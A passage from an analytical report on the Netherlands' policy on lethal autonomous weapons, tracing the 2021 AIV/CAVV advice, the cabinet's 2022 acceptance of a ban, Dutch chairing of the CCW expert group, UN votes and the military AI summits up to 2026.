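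The advisers' argument addresses the risk to bystanders but not to combatants. The rule of distinction also protects a wounded or surrendering soldier who is alone in a desert. The advisers described a South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-A1, that can recognise somebody dropping a weapon and raising their hands, but a wounded soldier may be unable to do either. PAX's objection to letting machines decide to kill also applies whatever the risk to civilians.

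### The Harpy changes category

In 2015 the AIV and CAVV used the Harpy as their standard example of an autonomous weapon. In 2021 they listed it as semi-autonomous, although they said they were keeping the 2015 definition. They took the new category from the ethics committee of the French defence ministry, which distinguishes "partially autonomous" weapons from fully autonomous ones that guide themselves and learn.

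| Test in the 2021 report | Result for the Harpy |
|---|---|
| 2015 definition: attacks targets that fit preset criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Autonomous |
| French category: cannot change its own criteria or start using lethal force without human intervention | Semi-autonomous, as the advisers listed it |
| Level five of the scale: selects and attacks targets from goals set beforehand, without further human involvement | Fully autonomous, and therefore unlawful |

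How to resolve the contradiction depends on what counts as human intervention. If a person must be involved in the attack itself, the Harpy belongs at level five. If launching the weapon is enough, the Harpy is semi-autonomous, but so is nearly every other weapon, because somebody normally decides to launch it. PAX had made a similar complaint about the wider loop in 2015.

Under the French definition, a ban would cover machines that rewrite their own attack criteria or start killing without any human order. Hardly anyone wants such machines, so states could easily accept the ban, but it would change little. A ban on everything at level five would outlaw a weapon that Azerbaijan had used in war the year before, and the countries that make or own such weapons would have strong reasons to refuse.

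The advisers did not choose between these readings. Their five criteria and Belhaj's definition both suggest a compromise of allowing the Harpy only for short missions in small areas without civilians. This seems the most workable option, although the Harpy would still fail the advisers' demand that operators be able to intervene. The compromise would also require dropping the statement that every weapon at level five is unlawful.

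### Liability when nobody is at fault

Spreading control over many people makes it harder to tell who is to blame when something goes wrong. In 2015 the advisers concluded that there was no accountability gap as long as people decided on deployment. In 2021 they wrote that it was "quite possible that nobody can be held legally liable", because everyone involved may have done their part properly.

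As before, the advisers thought recklessness could justify convicting an operator or commander, possibly under international law too. They also raised the possibility of punishing negligence. International criminal law does not do this, although Dutch law does in cases such as culpable homicide. But they considered it morally indefensible to convict an operator for an unforeseeable malfunction. Developers are even further from the battlefield, and others test their work before anyone uses it.

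States are easier to hold responsible. They must answer for violations committed with the weapons they use, and for failing to take proper care even if no damage follows. That leaves harm that involves neither a violation nor carelessness, for which the AIV and CAVV suggested considering strict liability. Under strict liability, a state pays for the damage whether or not it did anything wrong. Space law already contains such a rule. The advisers acknowledged that states would have to agree on new law to introduce one for autonomous weapons, so at least this part of the advice goes beyond making existing rules explicit.

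Under strict liability, the state would have to compensate the victims if a thoroughly tested weapon hit a bus because of a hidden sensor fault. It would owe nothing if the same weapon destroyed a military lorry in a lawful attack and the blast killed a passer-by. This exception is hard to avoid, because states would otherwise be liable for every lawful attack that harms civilians. But it means relatives must find out whether a death resulted from a defect or a lawful attack, and the armed forces will hold most of the evidence.

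Belhaj's proposal for data recorders could help victims. The ministers had told the Tweede Kamer in 2021 that every system the Netherlands acquires can already record data, though what it records varies. Such records would help victims only if somebody outside the armed forces could examine them.

### The cabinet accepts a ban

Members of parliament took up both parts of the advice within days. The defence minister had proposed discussing Belhaj's plan after the cabinet had evaluated its position (Tweede Kamer, 2021), but members debated it on 13 December. *Motie van het lid Van Ginneken c.s* (2021) cited the advisers' demand for an assessment of the surroundings before deployment and argued that parliament needed transparent information about new military technology. *Motie van het lid Van Wijngaarden c.s* (2021) stressed that NATO countries had to keep their technological superiority.

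The cabinet replied on 17 June 2022, more than six months after the report. Foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra and defence minister Kajsa Ollongren fully accepted the recommendation for a ban and promised to work for one internationally, for example through a CCW protocol. They wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted to clarify existing law without committing to a ban.

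The ministers attached conditions to their acceptance. The definition must not be so broad that it covers the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, which they considered important to national security, or so narrow that the ban has little effect. The states developing autonomous weapons would have to take part. The ministers also wanted the Dutch armed forces to be able to study fully autonomous weapons with allies, because opponents might use them. A ban on development would therefore have to allow defensive research, and negotiators would have to decide where such research ends and banned development begins.

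Hoekstra and Ollongren proposed to separate weapons that people can develop and use lawfully from those that they cannot. This avoids the confusion over levels of autonomy, but the ban will cover very little if a single lawful use is enough to exempt a weapon, because even a crude autonomous weapon might be lawful over an empty stretch of sea. Most of the protection would then have to come from rules on where and how people use the weapons it leaves out.

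The ministers called the advisers' five criteria good starting points for those rules. They declined to adopt a specific definition of meaningful human control, because the control needed to stop a missile at sea differs from the control needed in a crowded city. This is a good reason not to prescribe one fixed procedure, but a weaker one for having no definition, since a definition could name the judgments people must make and leave the method open. The ministers did say that preserving human judgment when someone uses a weapon was what mattered.

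They agreed that strict state liability is not part of current law. They promised to explore it and include it in the Dutch contribution to the talks. The Netherlands was already helping to fund a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on accountability.

#### Weapon reviews

The cabinet accepted only part of the advice on weapon reviews. It would keep urging other states to set up a review procedure, but it opposed an obligation to publish the results in full, citing state security and commercial confidentiality. It also wanted states to decide for themselves whether to put the procedure into national law.

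The advisers had wanted the AIRCW, the Dutch review committee, to take on a larger role, coordinating talks between the government, companies and research institutes. The ministers refused because this would blur its main task of giving a legal opinion. Their objection is sensible, because a committee that helps to organise the development of a weapon may find it harder to reject that weapon later.

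The AIRCW's legal position is fairly weak, because a minister can change its rules without a vote in parliament. The defence minister created it by ministerial decision in December 2007 to advise on conventional weapons and methods of warfare, on request or on its own initiative (Staatscourant, *Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik*, 2008). A later decision withdrew the original one (Staatscourant, 2014). Hoekstra and Ollongren promised to explore basing the committee in statute. They noted that it publishes its opinions online without confidential commercial and operational details, and that the defence minister makes the final decision on each weapon.

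Even with a statute, a review at the time of purchase could not settle whether a particular deployment is acceptable if the necessary control depends on the situation. Belhaj had asked that parliament discuss semi-autonomous weapons before each mission, and the ministers had answered that every system available on a mission had already passed a review. The advisers had supported Belhaj on this point and wanted the government's letters to parliament about military missions to pay more attention to such weapons. The ministers did not respond to that suggestion in 2022.

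#### Money, research and another update

The cabinet largely accepted the advice on investment. It supported joint development through NATO and the European Defence Fund, which does not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over attacks on people. It promised to press harder for common NATO standards, but did not want the Netherlands to depend completely on another country, even an ally, for certain technologies. Existing export controls would continue to apply, regardless of a weapon's level of autonomy.

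The ministers also endorsed "explainable AI", the advisers' requirement that people be able to understand how a system reaches its results. They wrote that the underlying models and data must be traceable and explainable at all times. The defence ministry was drawing up design guidelines and wanted auditors to be able to check algorithms against them. Commercial products would have to meet the same standards. The Netherlands Defence Academy was working on a system for verifying and accrediting the technology, and the ministry was funding research into cooperation between people and machines.

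Four months later, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), Belhaj welcomed the cabinet's statements and asked it to act on them. She said that how to apply meaningful human control was still something of a guess, and asked whether the armed forces should wait to use autonomous armed systems until they had worked out the concept and put it into practice. Derk Boswijk of the Christian Democrats feared that a treaty could leave the Netherlands vulnerable if other countries broke it. He wanted to act only together with NATO, and could imagine allowing autonomous air defence while restricting more mobile weapons.

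Finally, the advisers recommended that the government ask for another update in good time and check whether its efforts had led to actual regulation. The cabinet agreed to request an update "at a next key moment" but did not say what would count as one.

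## Dutch diplomacy after the advice: treaty talks, UN votes and military AI summits

Since the first advice, the Dutch government has pursued rules for autonomous weapons through the CCW, where its diplomats took part in the talks on binding rules. From 2023 it also organised summits at which governments endorse voluntary norms for military AI.

In their letter of June 2022, Hoekstra and Ollongren sorted the states in the CCW talks into roughly four groups:

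- states that consider existing law sufficient and oppose further measures;
- states that want to clarify existing law but are not, or not yet, ready to accept a ban and new obligations;
- states that want a ban, for example on fully autonomous weapons, and obligations for the weapons that remain permissible;
- states that want to ban a large number of autonomous weapons and regulate the others strictly.

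The Netherlands had long wanted only clarification, but it joined the states that combine a limited ban with obligations for other weapons when the cabinet accepted the advisers' proposal.

### From discussion to a two-tier approach

The Netherlands first pursued a modest aim in the CCW, a group of experts that would discuss autonomous weapons but not negotiate. The ministers told the Tweede Kamer that nearly all states supported such a group at the April 2016 meeting, and that only China and Russia openly expressed doubts. The CCW's review conference created the Group of Governmental Experts that December. The advisers had encouraged this, but the proposal had so much support that it hardly needed their encouragement.

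The advisers' influence is clearer in what the Dutch brought to the discussion. The ministers wanted the group to examine the advisers' "wider loop" and to agree on a definition as soon as possible. They chose a definition that covered some existing weapons because they thought studying how people control those weapons would show what to require of future ones. A working paper that the Netherlands submitted to the group in October 2017 contains the advisers' definition almost word for word.

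States never adopted the interpretive guide the advisers proposed. The closest they came was a list of eleven Guiding Principles, completed in 2019. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should review new weapons. The principles do not include the phrase "meaningful human control". They allow human-machine interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, which is compatible with the advisers' view that people can exercise control before launch, but also with most other views.

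Hoekstra and Ollongren called the principles the group's most tangible result. They added that states had agreed on the need to preserve human judgement, but not on what to call it. Some preferred "sufficient" or "appropriate" human control, others "human judgement" or "responsible governance". The ministers also corrected the advisers' use of the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", which does not necessarily mean a fully autonomous weapon in the international talks.

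In July 2022, a month after the cabinet's letter, the Netherlands submitted a joint paper with Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The seven countries proposed a two-tier approach in which states would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

This has the same structure as the 2021 advice, but the ban is narrow. An officer who launches a Harpy belongs to a chain of command, so the weapon would presumably be legal, subject to the second-tier rules. The advisers went further by stating that every weapon at level five of their scale is unlawful.

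The expert group moved in a similar direction in its report of May 2023. States agreed that they must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. For other weapons, they listed possible limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Three of these limits match the advisers' criteria. But those criteria drew heavily on the ICRC, so the overlap is weak evidence of Dutch influence.

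### Why the Netherlands moved in 2022

The order of events is the best evidence that the advice mattered. In June 2021, despite the ICRC's call for binding rules and Salima Belhaj's treaty proposal, the cabinet put off any change until the new advice arrived. It accepted a ban six months after the advisers recommended one. Hoekstra and Ollongren also wrote that the cabinet would use the advice and their response to it as the starting point for Dutch policy in the expert group.

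A new coalition had taken office in between, with Ollongren, a member of Belhaj's party D66, as defence minister. Ollongren's party membership probably explains little, because Sigrid Kaag, also of D66, was foreign minister when the cabinet turned Belhaj down.

The influence of allies is a more serious rival explanation. France and Germany had proposed a two-tier approach in 2021, before the advisers finished their report. A Dutch government that wanted to work with its European partners would have had good reason to join them whatever the AIV and CAVV recommended. Parliament had also pressed for binding rules since the Koopmans motion of 2019. Most plausibly, allies and parliament had already made a change in the cabinet's position likely, and the advice determined its timing and gave it a legal justification.

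The advice had less effect on where the Netherlands negotiated. Some states and civil society organisations wanted to leave the CCW for a forum where no single country could block a treaty, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions. The cabinet preferred to stay because the CCW includes all the relevant military powers, and Hoekstra and Ollongren doubted that a treaty without them would be effective. The advisers also preferred a CCW protocol.

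### A Dutch chair

In 2024 the Dutch disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, became chair of the expert group. For three years he led its work on a "rolling text", a draft of possible treaty elements that he revised after each round of talks. By September 2025, 42 states considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

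A chair's text is meant to find wording that every state can accept, including those that oppose a treaty, and is not a statement of national policy. In den Bosch was strict about this. In a UN transcript from before the last session, he says he will make no recommendation about what should follow the group's work and will leave that to the review conference. When he opened the session on 31 August 2026, he described the task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more" than the mandate (further UN transcript, 2026).

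His government was more willing to take credit. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen announced the group's agreement and said that the Netherlands "in its capacity as Chair" had helped shape it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This is a fair description of the process, but the contents were not a Dutch proposal, let alone the advisers' proposal.

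The chair had some room to steer the discussion. He wrote a background paper on human control, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that states spent part of the September 2025 session debating the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". "Context-appropriate" fits the cabinet's 2022 argument that the control needed depends on the situation. It is further from the advisers' position that the government should keep "meaningful human control" as the basis for regulation.

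#### What the text covers

The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. States had agreed to this description only provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was final until they had agreed on everything.

The Harpy clearly fits the description, and a Goalkeeper in automatic mode may fit it too. The cabinet wanted to keep the Goalkeeper out of any ban, but fitting the description does not by itself make a weapon prohibited, because the text sets out its prohibitions separately. Negotiators could therefore discuss what people may do with the Harpy without settling whether it is fully or only partly autonomous, a question the advisers had struggled with in 2021.

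The ICRC (2026) reviewed a later draft that August, called the description "workable and principled", and warned states not to weaken it. It drew particular attention to the paragraphs with prohibitions. In another UN transcript, in den Bosch told the preparatory committee for the review conference that the expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Lawyers then began to ask how much the states had really agreed on, a doubt already expressed in the subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?"

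#### What it requires of people

Human control remained the hardest subject. When in den Bosch discussed his latest changes online with observers, including campaign groups, in January 2026, they came away cautiously optimistic but still concerned (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). The final report refers to control and human judgement throughout, but states attach different weight to these references. According to a UN transcript, Turkey put on record that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the text should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

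Turkey's reading is close to the 2016 Dutch position on constant control, which did not require people to be able to intervene after launch. A text that requires no more than this would satisfy the 2015 advisers more than the 2021 advisers.

Critics thought the negotiators had conceded too much. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reported that the text had lost wording on human control and protection. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) is less critical, arguing that the report understates the progress states had made but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

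Another weakness is that the expert group's report places few direct obligations on the companies that build the weapons, as Willemsen (2026) points out in *Human Responsibility and Accountability* for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. The advisers had wanted control to begin with these companies. The centre's researchers want states to repeat the legal review whenever a system changes. This is a sensible addition, because a software update can alter how a weapon chooses its targets years after the AIRCW or its foreign equivalent has approved it.

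### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group had left the next step to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The Netherlands did not join them, which is notable because it had promised to work for a ban. It had just chaired the expert group and may have wanted to keep its reputation as a neutral broker.

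Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). This was not enough under the consensus rule. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the United States was among the countries that opposed a mandate to negotiate a ban.

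States agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the agreement "watered-down". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, considered it a significant achievement but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively.

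Both descriptions are defensible. States are now drafting an instrument, a step that the Netherlands and most other states would not accept in 2016. But the protocol that the advisers recommended in 2021 does not exist, and after ten years of expert meetings the states that oppose it can still block it.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no country can veto its resolutions. They do not bind states, but they show how much support a treaty might have. Austria led a series of resolutions on autonomous weapons from 2023 onwards. The Netherlands voted for the first three in the First Committee, which handles disarmament:

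| Year | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York for all UN members, including those outside the CCW. The 2025 resolution urged the CCW's members to complete their work with a view to negotiations. The United States voted for the first two and against the third, while Russia opposed all three.

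The Dutch votes are consistent with the policy of 2022 but are poor evidence that the advice influenced it, because more than 150 other countries, many of them unaware of the AIV or the CAVV, voted the same way. The votes also show that the Netherlands was willing to support discussions outside the CCW, as long as these did not replace the talks in Geneva.

### The summits on military AI

In 2022, Ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that military AI should be higher on the world's agenda and that the Netherlands would organise an international conference on it. The conference would cover more than autonomous weapons, but they promised to draw on the advice "where possible". The advisers' ten recommendations had not included such a conference.

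The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its *Call to Action*. They agreed that people should remain responsible and accountable for decisions when armed forces use AI, and invited one another to draw up national strategies and principles. The text neither bans nor defines autonomous weapons. Israel took part but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

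At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more specific *Blueprint for Action*. Among other things, it calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons.

Support fell sharply at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Netherlands was among only 35 of the 85 participating countries that endorsed the closing document. The United States and China did not sign. The document affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing.

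The Hague summit also produced a Global Commission of experts, with the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies as its secretariat. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), argued that states should build responsibility into military AI from the design stage onwards. The advisers had made a similar argument about control in 2021, though by then it was common among engineers and ethicists too.

#### Other voluntary commitments

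At the first summit, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which the Netherlands later endorsed. Signatories agree to review the legality of their systems, test them, train the people who use them and ensure that a system can be deactivated if it behaves unexpectedly. The Netherlands already accepted most of these measures at home. The declaration does not ban any weapon or require meaningful human control.

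In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea brought a resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly. The First Committee passed it by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 6 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. Talks have continued since, and *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes how recent UN discussions have added a new forum on the subject.

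#### Do the summits compete with a treaty?

Campaigners for a treaty have objected that voluntary texts let governments appear active while avoiding binding rules. Diplomats also have limited time, and a country that has signed a political declaration may feel less pressure to accept a protocol. The concern is plausible, since Hoekstra and Ollongren noted in 2022 that states in the CCW had repeatedly suggested a political declaration or code of conduct instead of a protocol.

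The Dutch reply is that the summits and the treaty talks deal with different subjects. Armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and maintain equipment, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not regulate these uses. The 2024 resolution explicitly kept the two subjects separate. The Netherlands also continued to work in the CCW, and chaired its expert group, while it promoted the summits. There is little sign that the summits held back the treaty talks, which produced no negotiating mandate because the United States, Russia and others opposed one.

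The main advantage of the military AI summits over a treaty was that the major military powers would take part. The United States and China both did so in The Hague, but by 2026 neither would endorse even a non-binding text.

The advisers' influence is also weakest at the summits. The summit texts share their concern with human responsibility, testing and training, but so do NATO's AI principles and the American declaration. None of the three summit documents includes the distinctive feature of the 2021 advice, an explicit ban combined with rules for everything else.
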